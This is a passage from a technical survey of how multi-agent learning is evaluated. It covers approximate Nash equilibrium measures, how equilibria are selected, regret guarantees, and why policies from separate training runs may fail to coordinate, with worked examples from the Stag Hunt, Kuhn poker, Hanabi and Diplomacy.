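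The 500-payoff game fails the test badly. After normalisation, Up-Left is an ε-equilibrium for ε = 0.00002, so for that ε or any larger one, the condition holds only with Δ = 1, and every game meets it at that value.

The Stag Hunt fails for a different reason. Its exact equilibria are far apart, so no Δ below 3/4 can cover them all, however small ε is. Awasthi and colleagues therefore define a weaker condition for games with several equilibria, which requires that at least one player can gain ε at distance Δ from any equilibrium. The Stag Hunt meets this condition with Δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.06 in the game's original payoffs. In fact, the profile is within 0.1 of one of the three equilibria whenever neither hunter can gain as much as 0.06, but the score does not show which one.

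To use such a guarantee, a researcher has to know that the game is stable, meaning that no policies far from the equilibria have low scores. This is easy to check when the policies consist of two probabilities, but not when they are neural networks.

### Well-supported equilibria

A deviation gain is an average, so a player can have a small gain while occasionally choosing a very bad action. A well-supported ε-equilibrium is stricter because each action played with positive probability must earn within ε of the best action. Every well-supported ε-equilibrium is also an ordinary ε-equilibrium, but the reverse is false.

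However, the well-supported score, which is the smallest such ε, can jump when a policy changes only slightly. Li and colleagues give a two-player game with an equilibrium in which the column player always chooses the second column. The first column would earn that player 0 instead of 1. If the player chooses it with probability 0.001, the deviation gain is only 0.001, but the well-supported score rises from 0 to 1. A neural network usually gives every action some positive probability, so its well-supported score would depend on the worst available action even if the network almost never chose it.

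Removing the rare bad actions solves this problem. Li and colleagues cite a theorem of Chen, Deng and Teng that an ε²/8-equilibrium of a two-player game with payoffs between 0 and 1 can be efficiently converted into a well-supported ε-equilibrium. The idea is as follows:

1. If a player's total gain is at most ε²/8, the player can put a probability of at most ε/4 on actions that are more than ε/2 worse than the best one.
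2. Move that probability to better actions. This changes the payoff of each of the opponent's actions by at most ε/4, and so changes the difference between any two of them by at most ε/2.
3. After both players have done this, every action still in use is within ε/2 + ε/2 = ε of the best.

The price is a much lower starting score: a well-supported score of 0.1 requires a NashGap of 0.00125.

Even then, the result may not be near an equilibrium. At Up-Left each player uses only one action, so the well-supported score is 0.01, the same as NashGap.

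### Measuring distance between policies

Gemp and colleagues propose a measure that uses probabilities instead of payoffs. They study games in which players can rank their actions but cannot put numbers on outcomes, so there are no gains to calculate. They measure the distance from each player's policy to the nearest best response to the others' current policies, and report the largest. Under a suitable distance function, each player's distance is the probability the player puts on actions that are not best responses.

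This measure does not change when payoffs are rescaled, and it detects the problem at Up-Left, where the row player plays the wrong action with probability 1. But it can also jump near an equilibrium. In the Stag Hunt, it is 0 at the mixed equilibrium, where both hunters choose stag with probability 0.75. If both lower that probability to 0.74, hare becomes the only best response and the measure jumps to 0.74, although the equilibrium is only 0.01 away.

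Gemp and colleagues remove the jumps by replacing the best response with a smoothed version that changes continuously with the other agents' policies. The smoothed measure depends on the amount of smoothing, and it need not be zero exactly at the original equilibria. They also say it is unclear how to extend the measure to regret over a sequence of rounds.

A low value does not guarantee a nearby equilibrium either, because the nearest best response may not be part of an equilibrium. Suppose a train passenger can pay the fare or dodge it. Compared with paying, dodging gains 1 if there is no inspection and loses 99 if there is. The inspector loses 1 by checking a passenger who has paid, gains 1 by catching a dodger, and gets 0 by not checking. In the only equilibrium, the inspector checks 1% of the time and the passenger dodges half the time.

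Suppose the inspector checks 2% of the time and the passenger always pays. Paying is the passenger's best response, and the inspector could gain only 0.02 by never checking. The inspector takes the wrong action with probability 0.02, so the new measure is also 0.02, even though the passenger's policy is 0.5 away from equilibrium.

The four measures can disagree in almost every way:

| Profile | NashConv | Strategy distance to nearest equilibrium | Well-supported score | Largest distance to a best response |
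|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up-Left | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Down-Right with 1% errors | 9.89 | 0.01 | 495 | 0.01 |
| Both hunt stag with probability 0.74 | 0.059 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.74 |
| Passenger always pays, 2% inspections | 0.02 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.02 |

Only the strategy distance directly measures how close a profile is to an equilibrium, and calculating it requires knowing where the equilibria are. Researchers can do this in small games, and at least one experiment has measured the distance to the closest equilibrium. In larger games, they usually have to rely on how much players could gain by deviating, which, as Awasthi and colleagues point out, is easy to check even when the distance to an equilibrium is hard to determine.

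## Equilibria with the same score and different payoffs

A score of zero does not determine which equilibrium the players have reached. Their payoffs can differ greatly between equilibria in a general-sum game, though not in a two-player zero-sum game.

### Why payoffs agree in zero-sum games

Suppose a two-player zero-sum game has two equilibria, (π₁, π₂) and (ρ₁, ρ₂).

1. Player 1 cannot gain by switching from π₁ to ρ₁ while player 2 plays π₂, so u₁(π₁, π₂) ≥ u₁(ρ₁, π₂).
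2. Player 2 cannot gain by switching from ρ₂ to π₂ while player 1 plays ρ₁. Whatever player 2 loses, player 1 wins, so u₁(ρ₁, π₂) ≥ u₁(ρ₁, ρ₂).
3. Together, these give u₁(π₁, π₂) ≥ u₁(ρ₁, ρ₂). Exchanging the two equilibria gives the opposite inequality, so the payoffs are equal.

The second step fails in a general-sum game, where one player's loss need not be the other's gain.

Equilibrium policies in a zero-sum game can still differ. In an equilibrium of Kuhn poker, player 1 can bluff with the Jack at any frequency from zero to one third, provided the rest of the policy changes to match. In *Which Nash Equilibrium?*, Leal (2026) ran six solution methods on six small zero-sum games with known sets of equilibria to find out which equilibrium each method reaches.

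The main comparison was between CFR+ and Regularized Nash Dynamics (R-NaD). CFR+, a faster version of counterfactual regret minimisation, returns an average of its past policies. R-NaD returns its latest policy, and pulls every update towards a reference policy that it resets from time to time. In Kuhn poker, R-NaD bluffed 18.0% of the time and CFR+ 6.8%. The equilibrium with the highest entropy, which spreads probability most evenly over the actions, bluffs 20.1% of the time.

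Leal then generated 180 random games, each with many equilibria. Both methods converged in 162 of them. R-NaD reached the highest-entropy equilibrium in all 162, while CFR+ reached one with lower entropy in 94% of them. More computation did not reduce this difference. In one game, CFR+ moved further from the highest-entropy equilibrium between 2,000 and 200,000 iterations, even as its exploitability continued to fall.

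The choice of equilibrium therefore depended on the method. The seed could not affect it, because the methods made exact calculations from a fixed starting point and used no random numbers. The experiment therefore does not show whether seeds matter when neural networks learn from sampled play. The starting point did affect the choice. When Leal changed R-NaD's initial reference policy, its bluffing frequency in Kuhn poker varied between 8% and 18%, and every result was an exact equilibrium.

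A follow-up, *The Curvature Shadow* (Leal, 2026), varied the strength of R-NaD's pull towards the reference policy in Kuhn poker. Learning was stable at fourteen settings, and all fourteen runs had a NashConv of zero to within rounding error, with bluffing frequencies from 17.9% to 18.9%. A weaker pull generally brought the bluffing frequency closer to 20.1%, until the pull was too weak to keep learning stable.

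All these policies earn player 1 the same −1/18 of a chip per hand against a best-responding opponent, and they differ only against opponents who make mistakes. Leal tested the Kuhn poker policies against 25 opponents who folded or called too often to varying degrees. R-NaD's policy never earned less than CFR+'s, but its advantage was always below 0.02 chips per hand. In two of the other games, CFR+'s policy did better against 17 of 25 opponents. Exploitability alone does not capture this small but real difference between policies in such games.

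### How many equilibria a game can have

In a pure coordination game, two players each choose one of n actions and get 1 each if they match and 0 otherwise. A player's expected payoff from an action is therefore the probability that the partner chooses it. In equilibrium, each player uses only the partner's most likely actions, so both must choose from the same set with equal probabilities. Each non-empty set of actions gives one equilibrium, so there are 2ⁿ − 1 equilibria.

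Suppose two players each choose one of ten actions, and both get 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. This game has 1,023 Nash equilibria, one for each nonempty set of actions that both players can mix over uniformly. NashConv is zero at all of them, but each player's expected payoff is 1/k when they mix over k actions. Each player therefore gets 1 in ten of the equilibria, 0.2 or less in 638, and 0.1 in the one that uses every action.

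*Rank-1 Games With Exponentially Many Nash Equilibria* (2012) reports that an n by n game in which both players always get the same payoff has at most 2ⁿ − 1 equilibria, unless it is degenerate. Degenerate games have special ties among their payoffs and can have infinitely many equilibria. In 1997 Quint and Shubik conjectured that this limit holds for all nondegenerate n by n games. *A Stable-Set Bound and Maximal Numbers of Nash Equilibria in Bimatrix Games* (2024) proves the conjecture for five actions per player, where the limit is 31, and earlier work covered smaller games. The conjecture fails for six or more actions. Von Stengel found a 6 by 6 game with 75 equilibria, more than the 63 the conjecture allows.

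As in the Stag Hunt, learning in small steps rarely settles on the mixed equilibria of a coordination game. But the pure equilibria can also differ in payoff. Suppose matching on action 1 gives each player a payoff of 1, matching on action 2 gives 2, and so on up to 10. The game still has 1,023 equilibria. In each of the ten pure ones, a player who switches alone gets nothing, so learning can settle on any of them. Ten training runs could all finish with a score of zero but with payoffs anywhere from 1 to 10.

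### Does a lower score mean a better learning method?

Researchers who rank learning methods by score alone rely on an argument with three premises:

1. A learning method should bring the players to an equilibrium.
2. A lower score means that the players are closer to an equilibrium.
3. It does not matter which equilibrium they reach.

The premise about closeness is true if "closer" means the players have less to gain by deviating, though their policies may still be far from any equilibrium. Whether the other two hold depends on what the learning is for.

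Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006), in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, criticised researchers for proving that methods converge to equilibrium without explaining why that should be the goal. They also noted that most of this work looked at the play the learners converged to instead of their payoffs. One of their examples is the following game, with the row player's payoff first.

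| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

Down always gives the row player 1 more than Up, and the column player's best response to Down is Left. Down-Left is therefore the only equilibrium, and it gives the row player 2 and the column player 1. If the game repeats and the row player keeps choosing Up, a column player who notices will switch to Right, and the two will then get 3 and 2. Both get more than at the equilibrium, but Up-Right has a worse NashConv, 1 instead of 0, because the row player could gain 1 by switching to Down. Shoham and colleagues conclude that a player in such a setting is always teaching as well as learning.

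A defender of equilibrium can reply that we should score the repeated game instead of a single round. If policies can depend on earlier rounds, Up-Right can be part of an equilibrium, because the row player keeps choosing Up to avoid the column player answering Down with Left. This reply keeps the premise that players should reach an equilibrium, but it makes the choice among equilibria matter much more. By the folk theorem, players who care about their long-run average payoffs can sustain in equilibrium almost any payoffs that give each of them more than they could guarantee themselves alone. Always playing Down-Left is still an equilibrium of the repeated game, so both the better and the worse outcome would score zero.

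Another objection concerns opponents who don't play equilibrium policies. The equilibrium policy in rock-paper-scissors cannot win on average, even against weak opponents. Shoham and colleagues point out that the winners of rock-paper-scissors tournaments are never equilibrium players. They accept that equilibria are more useful in simple games that repeat many times, and that approximate equilibria have helped people build strong poker programs.

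Their proposal was that researchers should state which of five goals they are pursuing. Each goal calls for a different test:

- Computing an equilibrium. A low score is a direct measure of success.
- Describing how people, animals or organisations learn. The test is whether the model matches their behaviour.
- Finding learning rules that are in equilibrium with each other. The relevant deviation is to a different learning rule, not to a different action in one round.
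- Controlling a team with a shared goal. The test is how well the team does, since its members are not free to deviate.
- Earning a high reward against a given class of opponents. Convergence to equilibrium is not a goal in itself.

The journal *Artificial Intelligence* published several replies. Fudenberg and Levine (2007), in *An economist's perspective on multi-agent learning*, considered only some of the five categories important for economics. Stone (2007), in *Multiagent learning is not the answer. It is the question*, argued that multi-agent learning covers more than game theory can usefully describe, which gives equilibrium an even smaller role. Tuyls and Parsons (2007), in *What evolutionary game theory tells us about multiagent learning*, approached the question through evolutionary game theory.

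Stability is still a good reason to care about the score. If a player is still learning and could gain a lot by switching policies, its policy will probably change, so the current payoffs may not last. This is a reason to distrust results with high scores, but it does not help us choose between two equilibria, because no player can gain by switching policies on its own in either one.

### What low regret still guarantees

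Some learning methods aim for low regret instead of equilibrium. In two-player zero-sum games, low regret brings the players' average policies close to an equilibrium. *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Gibson, 2013) investigates what low regret achieves in other games.

One result concerns dominated policies. A policy is strictly dominated if some other policy earns more whatever the other players do. Removing the dominated policies from a game can leave further policies dominated, and so on. Gibson proved that regret matching, a common method, eventually stops playing any policy that this process would remove. Regret matching keeps a total for each action of how much more the player would have earned by always choosing it, and then chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals. The proof works roughly as follows:

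1. Suppose an action earns at least ε less than some alternative in every round. After T rounds, its total is at least εT below the highest total.
2. The highest total grows more slowly than T, because the method has low regret. The dominated action's total therefore becomes negative at some point and stays negative.
3. Regret matching gives such an action a probability of zero.
4. Once the players have stopped using the dominated actions, the same reasoning applies to any actions that are now dominated.

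In the game of Shoham and colleagues, the row player will therefore stop choosing Up, and the column player will then stop choosing Right. They end at Down-Left, where both earn less than at Up-Right. In the Stag Hunt neither action is dominated, so the result does not rule out either one.

The result also applies only to the players' current policies, not to their averages. Suppose the row player's action A earns 3 against a and 0 against b, B earns 0 against a and 3 against b, and C earns 2 against either. The column player always gets 0. If play alternates between A-a and B-b, the row player earns 3 in every round and would have earned only 2 by always choosing C, so neither player has positive regret. But the row player's average policy, which chooses A and B half the time each, earns 1.5 against either column action, so C strictly dominates it. Gibson gives a game with the same property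 and suggests using current policies instead of averages when there are more than two players.

Gibson proved a bound for two-player games that are nearly zero-sum. If each player's regret per round is at most ε and the players' payoffs always add up to between −δ and δ, their average policies form a 2(ε + δ)-equilibrium. In the Stag Hunt, the payoffs add up to between 3 and 8. Subtracting a constant centres this range on zero and gives δ = 2.5. Even with zero regret, the bound is then 5, which is more than the largest possible gain in the game.

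These guarantees are weak, but methods with no stronger guarantees can still do well. Gibson's program, which used counterfactual regret minimisation, won the three-player Texas Hold'em events at the 2012 Annual Computer Poker Competition. In a mock tournament of Kuhn poker, avoiding dominated actions was enough to win.

### A test on 600 games

The dispute is partly empirical, since we can measure whether learners that get closer to equilibrium also earn more. In *Empirically Evaluating Multiagent Learning Algorithms*, Zawadzki, Lipson and Leyton-Brown (2008) measured this in the largest experiment they knew of at the time. They built a software platform, MALT, and used it to run 11 algorithms on 600 two-player games from 13 families, with two to ten actions per player and payoffs between 0 and 1. Every algorithm played every other algorithm and itself in both roles, for a total of 72,600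 matches. Each match lasted 100,000 rounds, and they analysed the last 10,000.

Strategy distance was the largest difference between the players' action frequencies and the probabilities in the nearest equilibrium. For all 11 algorithms, runs that ended closer to an equilibrium tended to earn higher rewards. Differences between the families of games could explain part of this, but the pattern also held within most families. Lower regret was also correlated with higher reward for every algorithm.

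The clearest exception was the Traveler's Dilemma. In a standard version, two travellers who have lost identical suitcases each claim between 2 and 100 dollars. The airline pays both the lower claim. If the claims differ, it adds 2 dollars for the traveller who claimed less and subtracts 2 from the other's payment. If both claim 100, either could get 101 by claiming 99. The same reasoning applies to every claim above 2, so the only equilibrium is for both to claim 2. Two travellers who claim 100 have a NashConv of 2 and get 100 each, while two who claim 2 have a NashConv of 0 and get 2 each. In the experiment, greater distance from equilibrium was associated with higher reward in this game, the War of Attrition and a game about guessing two-thirds of the average.

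Results for the AWESOME algorithm show why it matters which equilibrium the players reach. AWESOME chooses an equilibrium in advance and plays its strategy from that equilibrium as long as the opponent seems to be doing the same. It reached an equilibrium in 54.3% of all its runs and in nearly all its runs against itself, yet it earned less against itself than against other algorithms.

The cause was probably the choice of equilibrium. Zawadzki and colleagues had AWESOME use the first equilibrium that a standard solver found, whatever its payoffs. AWESOME converged more often than any other algorithm to Pareto-dominated equilibria, where another equilibrium would give at least one player more and nobody less, and it tended to earn less in those runs. An algorithm called "determined", which always plays its part in the equilibrium that pays it the most, reached equilibrium about as often,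 in 53.1% of its runs, but it more often reached one that was not Pareto-dominated.

The study probably understates this problem because 58.5% of its games had only one equilibrium. Zawadzki and colleagues expected the convergence results to differ in a collection with fewer such games.

The correlation also compares runs of the same algorithm, so it does not show that algorithms that get closer to equilibrium are better. Q-learning, which treats the opponent as part of the environment, and RVσ(t), a gradient method, had the highest average rewards, 0.714 and 0.710. Both earned significantly more than the algorithms AWESOME and determined, which reached equilibrium in more than half their runs. These results date from 2008 and come from games with small payoff tables, so they are weak evidence about neural networks in large sequential games.

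### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

Game theorists have proposed criteria for choosing among equilibria. The two best known, from Harsanyi and Selten's work, conflict in the Stag Hunt.

An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if every player prefers it to the other equilibria. In the Stag Hunt, the payoff-dominant equilibrium is for both players to hunt stag. Some games have no such equilibrium. For example, two friends may want to meet but prefer different cafés, with payoffs of 2 and 1 if they meet at one café, or 1 and 2 if they meet at the other.

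Risk dominance concerns how much a player loses by being wrong about the other player. In a game with two players, two actions each and two pure equilibria, we take each equilibrium, work out what each player would lose by deviating from it alone, and multiply the two losses. The equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant. A hunter loses 1 by deviating from the stag equilibrium and 3 by deviating from the hare equilibrium, so the products are 1 and 9, and hunting hare is risk-dominant. In the café game, both products are 2, so risk dominance does not select an equilibrium there either.

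Learning can favour the risk-dominant equilibrium even when everyone would prefer the other one. With random starting points, gradient learning in the Stag Hunt reaches the hare equilibrium seven times out of eight. Occasional mistakes also favour hare in a large population of hunters who meet at random. If everyone hunts stag, hare becomes the better choice once more than a quarter of the hunters switch by mistake, whereas if everyone hunts hare, more than three-quarters have to switch before stag becomes better.

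No score based on deviation gains can identify the payoff-dominant equilibrium. If each hunter again receives a bonus of 5 whenever the other hunts hare, the scores stay the same, but hunting hare together becomes the payoff-dominant equilibrium. Hunting hare is still risk-dominant, because risk dominance depends only on what players would gain or lose by switching.

Policies near the lower-payoff equilibrium can even get a better score than policies near the higher-payoff one. If both hunters choose the wrong action 1% of the time, NashConv is about 0.019 near the stag equilibrium and 0.059 near the hare equilibrium, because a mistake reduces a hunter's payoff more when the other player is hunting hare. The hunters with the lower score earn more in the original game but less when the bonus is added.

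Researchers can also design the learning process to reach a particular equilibrium. *Metric-Based Equilibrium Selection in Noncooperative Differentiable Games* (Mahesh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from ordinary gradient learning, in which each player moves in the direction that most improves its own payoff. It then multiplies the players' combined step by a matrix that depends on their current policies. Every player's gradient is zero at an equilibrium of this process, so the matrix cannot move the equilibrium, though it can make learning move away from one that used to attract it. In a version of the Stag Hunt where hunters choose how strongly to commit to the stag, the method selected the payoff-dominant equilibrium.

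The method requires the designer to know both equilibria in advance. If each player has only one adjustable number, the method must also combine the players' gradients, because rescaling each player's step separately cannot make a stable equilibrium unstable. When the method works, it leads to better payoffs than ordinary gradient learning, but both end with a score of zero.

### Accepting a small gain for a higher total payoff

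Even the best equilibrium can be worse for everyone than some profile that is not an equilibrium. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (2025) gives a two-player example in which each player gets 5 in an equilibrium and 6 in an outcome that is not an equilibrium. To solve this, the paper extends the game with commitments. Another option is to keep the game unchanged and accept profiles in which players have a small incentive to deviate.

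Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation*, define an "exploitability welfare frontier", which gives the highest total payoff available for each level of incentive to deviate. They allow a mediator to coordinate the players' actions, and limit how much any player could gain by deciding in advance to ignore the mediator. For a joint distribution μ over actions, the frontier is

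EWF(ε) = max over μ of E[u₁(a) + … + uₙ(a)], where no player's coarse correlated gap exceeds ε.

They use "exploitability" for the largest of these gaps. One of their examples is a Prisoner's Dilemma with the following payoffs.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0.6, 0.6 | 0, 1 |
| Defect | 1, 0 | 0.2, 0.2 |

In the only equilibrium both players defect, for a total of 0.4. Suppose instead that the mediator picks one player at random to cooperate and tells the other to defect. Each player now gets 0.5 on average and could get 0.6 by always defecting. Allowing a gain of 0.1 therefore raises the total from 0.4 to 1.0. After that, further increases cost more:

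| Largest gain allowed | Highest total payoff |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.05 | 0.7 |
| 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 0.25 | 1.1 |
| 0.4 | 1.2 |

At a deviation gain of 0.4, both players always cooperate. Much of the early improvement depends on the mediator. If the players act independently and cooperate with equal probability, a deviation gain of 0.1 each allows them to cooperate only about 37% of the time, for a total payoff of 0.79. The frontier for coordinated play can therefore be too optimistic for separately trained policies that share no signal.

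When payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and players are allowed to gain up to ε by deviating, a mediator can always achieve at least a fraction ε of the highest possible total payoff. It can choose the outcome with the highest total with probability ε and an equilibrium otherwise, and no player can then gain more than ε by deviating. The actual frontier is often much higher than this bound, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but computing it is NP-hard for many types of large game, even when ε is zero.

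In the Stag Hunt the frontier is flat because the stag equilibrium already gives the highest total, and the difficulty is reaching it. Liu and colleagues ran four standard low-regret algorithms on their version of the game, and all four converged to the worse equilibrium. Their own method, which reached the better one, minimises the average gain available to any group of players who deviate together, whereas NashConv considers only players who deviate alone. With Skyrms's payoffs, two hare hunters could gain 1 each by switching to stag together, while two stag hunters could gain nothing, so a measure that includes joint deviations gives the two equilibria different scores.

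## Why policies from different runs may not work together

NashConv scores a complete profile, whose policies have usually learned together in one run. After training, a policy may have to play with policies from other runs. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, give the example of self-driving cars from different manufacturers, which share the road without having trained together. Even if each manufacturer's cars have a NashConv of zero as a group, a mixture of cars from different manufacturers may not.

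### Interchangeable equilibria

Equilibria are interchangeable if the players can take their policies from different equilibria and still be at an equilibrium. This is always true in two-player zero-sum games. If run A ends at the equilibrium (π₁, π₂) and run B at the equilibrium (ρ₁, ρ₂) in such a game, then (π₁, ρ₂) is also an equilibrium.

1. Both equilibria give player 1 the same payoff, the game's value v.
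2. In run A, π₂ is the best reply to π₁, and in a zero-sum game the best reply is also the most harmful one. So no policy of player 2 can hold π₁ below v, and player 1 gets at least v in the mixed pair.
3. In run B, ρ₁ is the best reply to ρ₂ and earns v. So no policy earns player 1 more than v against ρ₂.
4. Player 1 therefore gets exactly v, and neither player can improve on that by switching alone.

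A similar result holds for approximate equilibria. In these games, NashConv is the sum of two shortfalls, each of which depends on only one player's policy. If we pair one player's policy from one run with the other player's policy from another, the pair's NashConv is therefore at most the sum of the two runs' scores. For example, if both runs have a NashConv of 0.01, the new pair has a NashConv of at most 0.02.

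In a general-sum game, step 1 fails because equilibria can have different payoffs, and step 2 fails because player 2's best reply need not be the one that hurts player 1 most. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) covers only two-player zero-sum games, partly because it is unclear which policies would be desirable with more players.

### Stag hunters from different runs

Suppose run A of the Stag Hunt ends with both players hunting stag and run B with both hunting hare. Each run has a NashConv of 0. The table shows what happens when the row player comes from one run and the column player from the other.

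| Row player from | Column player from | Payoffs | Deviation gains | NashConv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 4, 4 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| B | B | 3, 3 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| A | B | 0, 3 | 3, 1 | 4 |
| B | A | 3, 0 | 1, 3 | 4 |

When A's row player meets B's column player, the row player hunts stag alone and gets 0, but could get 3 by hunting hare. The column player gets 3 and could get 4 by joining the stag hunt. NashConv is 4, the highest of any profile in the game, even though both policies come from runs with a perfect score.

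Gradient learning from random starting points reaches the stag equilibrium in one run out of eight. Two independent runs therefore end at different equilibria with probability 2 × 1/8 × 7/8, or about 22%.

### Three-player Kuhn poker

With three players, interchangeability can fail even in a zero-sum game. Three-player Kuhn poker has the same rules as the two-player game but uses four cards, numbered 1 to 4. In *A Parameterized Family of Equilibrium Profiles for Three-Player Kuhn Poker*, Szafron, Gibson and Sturtevant (2013) found a large family of equilibria by examining solutions that counterfactual regret minimisation had reached from different seeds.

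In all of these equilibria, player 1 starts by checking. Player 2 then sometimes bets with one of the two lowest cards. Let β be the frequency of these bets with the 1 or with the 2, whichever is larger. It can be anything from 0 to 1/4, and the payoffs in chips per hand are

- player 1: −(1/2 + β)/24
- player 2: −1/48
- player 3: (1 + β)/24.

Player 2 can move 1/96 of a chip per hand from player 1 to player 3 by raising β from 0 to 1/4, without lowering its own payoff. NashConv stays at zero for every β in this range. *Simplified three player Kuhn poker* (Billingham, 2017) reports that one player can also move profit between the other two in an even smaller game, if the pot is large enough.

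Szafron and colleagues give an example in which players 2 and 3 take their policies from different equilibria. Player 2 then earns 1/96 of a chip less than in any equilibrium of the family, and could recover it by switching policies. If everyone plays a policy from the family, player 2 can avoid this loss by betting equally often with the two lowest cards, so some equilibrium policies are safer than others.

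Their conditions also allow a larger failure. To deter player 1 from bluffing, player 2 or player 3 must sometimes call (match) a bet when holding the 3. With β = 0, player 3 can call half the time with the 3 while player 2 never does, or the reverse. Suppose run A ends with the first arrangement and run B with the second. If we take player 2 from A and player 3 from B, neither calls with the 3.

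Player 1 can now do better by betting with the 1. In two deals out of six, neither opponent has the 4, both fold, and player 1 wins 2 chips. In the other four, player 1 loses 2 chips. The average loss is 2/3 of a chip, compared with 1 chip for checking and then folding. The same is true of the 2, and player 1 holds one of these cards half the time, so the deviation gain is 1/6 of a chip per hand. But the mixed players' actual payoffs are the same as in runs A and B, because player 1's policy never bets with these cards.

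### Cross-play in Hanabi

Researchers use cross-play to test policies from different runs together. They train a method several times and fill in a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the average payoff when player 1 uses the policy from run i and player 2 uses the policy from run j. The diagonal contains the self-play results, and the other entries are the cross-play results. If the players' payoffs differ, there is a separate matrix for each player.

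Much of this research uses Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They give each other a limited number of hints about colours and ranks, and share a score of at most 25. Players who have learned together can give a hint a private meaning. Hu and colleagues describe two agents from different runs. One hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but the other understood the hint as "play your second card".

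They trained 12 agents with each of four methods, using four network architectures and three seeds.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified Action Decoder (SAD) | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with an extra prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

In self-play with SAD, neither player can gain more than 1.03 points on average by deviating, because the average score is already 23.97 and the maximum is 25. In cross-play, each player could raise the average score from 2.52 to 23.97 by switching to the policy that its partner trained with. Each player's gain therefore averages at least 21.45 points, and NashConv averages at least 42.9.

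Hu and colleagues' Other-Play method prevents some private conventions by randomly relabelling the game during training. In Hanabi, each agent sees its own random permutation of the colours, so it cannot rely on a particular colour having a special meaning. Hu and colleagues illustrate the idea with a game in which two players are rewarded only if they choose the same one of ten levers. Nine levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine, so players from two separate runs match only one time in nine. With Other-Play, players from every run choose the tenth lever, so they get 0.9 with any partner from another run. NashConv is zero for both methods, because both players choosing the same lever is an equilibrium whichever lever it is.

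The SAD agents differed in architecture as well as seed, so the seed alone may not have caused the whole drop to 2.52. A published self-play agent, which Hu and colleagues selected for its good cross-play, scored 23.99 with itself and 20.99 with agents that differed only in seed.

More recent experiments show that a different random seed can be enough to stop policies from working together. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, ran proximal policy optimisation four or five times for each version of Hanabi, with the same architecture and settings. They varied the entropy bonus, a reward during training for spreading probability over several actions. After training, the agents always chose their most probable action.

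| Players | Self-play, low bonus | Cross-play, low bonus | Self-play, higher bonus | Cross-play, higher bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

With the low bonus, self-play scores are slightly higher, but policies from different runs are often useless together. The higher bonus almost eliminates the gap between self-play scores and scores across runs for two to four players. Forkel and colleagues proved that if the bonus is large enough, exact gradient learning with a separate set of action probabilities for each situation reaches the same profile from every starting point.

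That profile is not always good. In one of their examples, Alice sees a cat or a dog and can send Bob one of two signals. The pair gains 10 points if Bob guesses the animal correctly and loses 10 if he doesn't. Two separately trained pairs may use opposite codes, so a mixed pair always guesses wrong. Alice can also give up 8 points to show Bob the pet, for a safe total of 2, or quit for 1 point. When the bonus was large enough to prevent private codes, Alice learned to quit, because she could not rely on Bob to guess correctly even after he saw the pet. In Yokai, a newer cooperative benchmark, the gap closed only when the bonus was so large that the policies performed very poorly.

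Separate teams would also write their own code, which might cause further mismatches. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* by training Other-Play agents in Yokai with 22 implementations and eight seeds each. They varied details such as the network type and the learning-rate schedule, and discarded 11 implementations that did badly in self-play. Among the rest, cross-play scores averaged 4.89 within an implementation and 4.85 between implementations. For this method and game, changing only the seed was a reasonable substitute for changing the code.

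### Diplomacy with seven players

Diplomacy is a zero-sum board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. Players often need each other's help. A unit can support another player's attack, but only if its order exactly matches the attack. In the no-press version, players cannot talk, so they have to rely on conventions. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play. They tested single agents in games with six copies of another agent. An agent that does as well as the others in such a game scores 14.3%, one seventh of the total.

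| Single agent | Six opponents | Single agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| Agent that started from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |

When agents from two training runs of the Diplomacy agent DORA play together, an agent from either run does badly if all the other players are copies of the agent from the other run. Bakhtin and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the runs reached different equilibria.

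At an equilibrium, nobody can gain by switching alone, so we would expect a single newcomer to score low. None of the tested agents scored above 14.3% against six copies of DORA, so these tests found no gain from switching. But a single player scored 36.3% against six SearchBots, which means that one of seven SearchBots could gain at least 22 percentage points on average by switching. Seven SearchBots are therefore far from equilibrium in payoff.

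But better deviations from DORA may exist. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, DORA beat top human players, yet a program that Bakhtin and colleagues trained specifically to exploit it won 90.5% of the time. The policies from the seven-player runs may also be far from any equilibrium, in which case their incompatibility would not show that the game has several equilibria. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) later built on DORA's method but kept the learned policies close to human play.

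### When self-play policies stay safe

Self-play has nevertheless produced strong programs for multiplayer poker. MacQueen and Wright (2023) try to explain why in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*. They define a player's vulnerability as the most its payoff can fall if it keeps its policy and the other players change theirs. A hunter's vulnerability is 4 at the stag equilibrium and 0 at the hare equilibrium. A researcher can also limit the other players to policies that self-play might produce.

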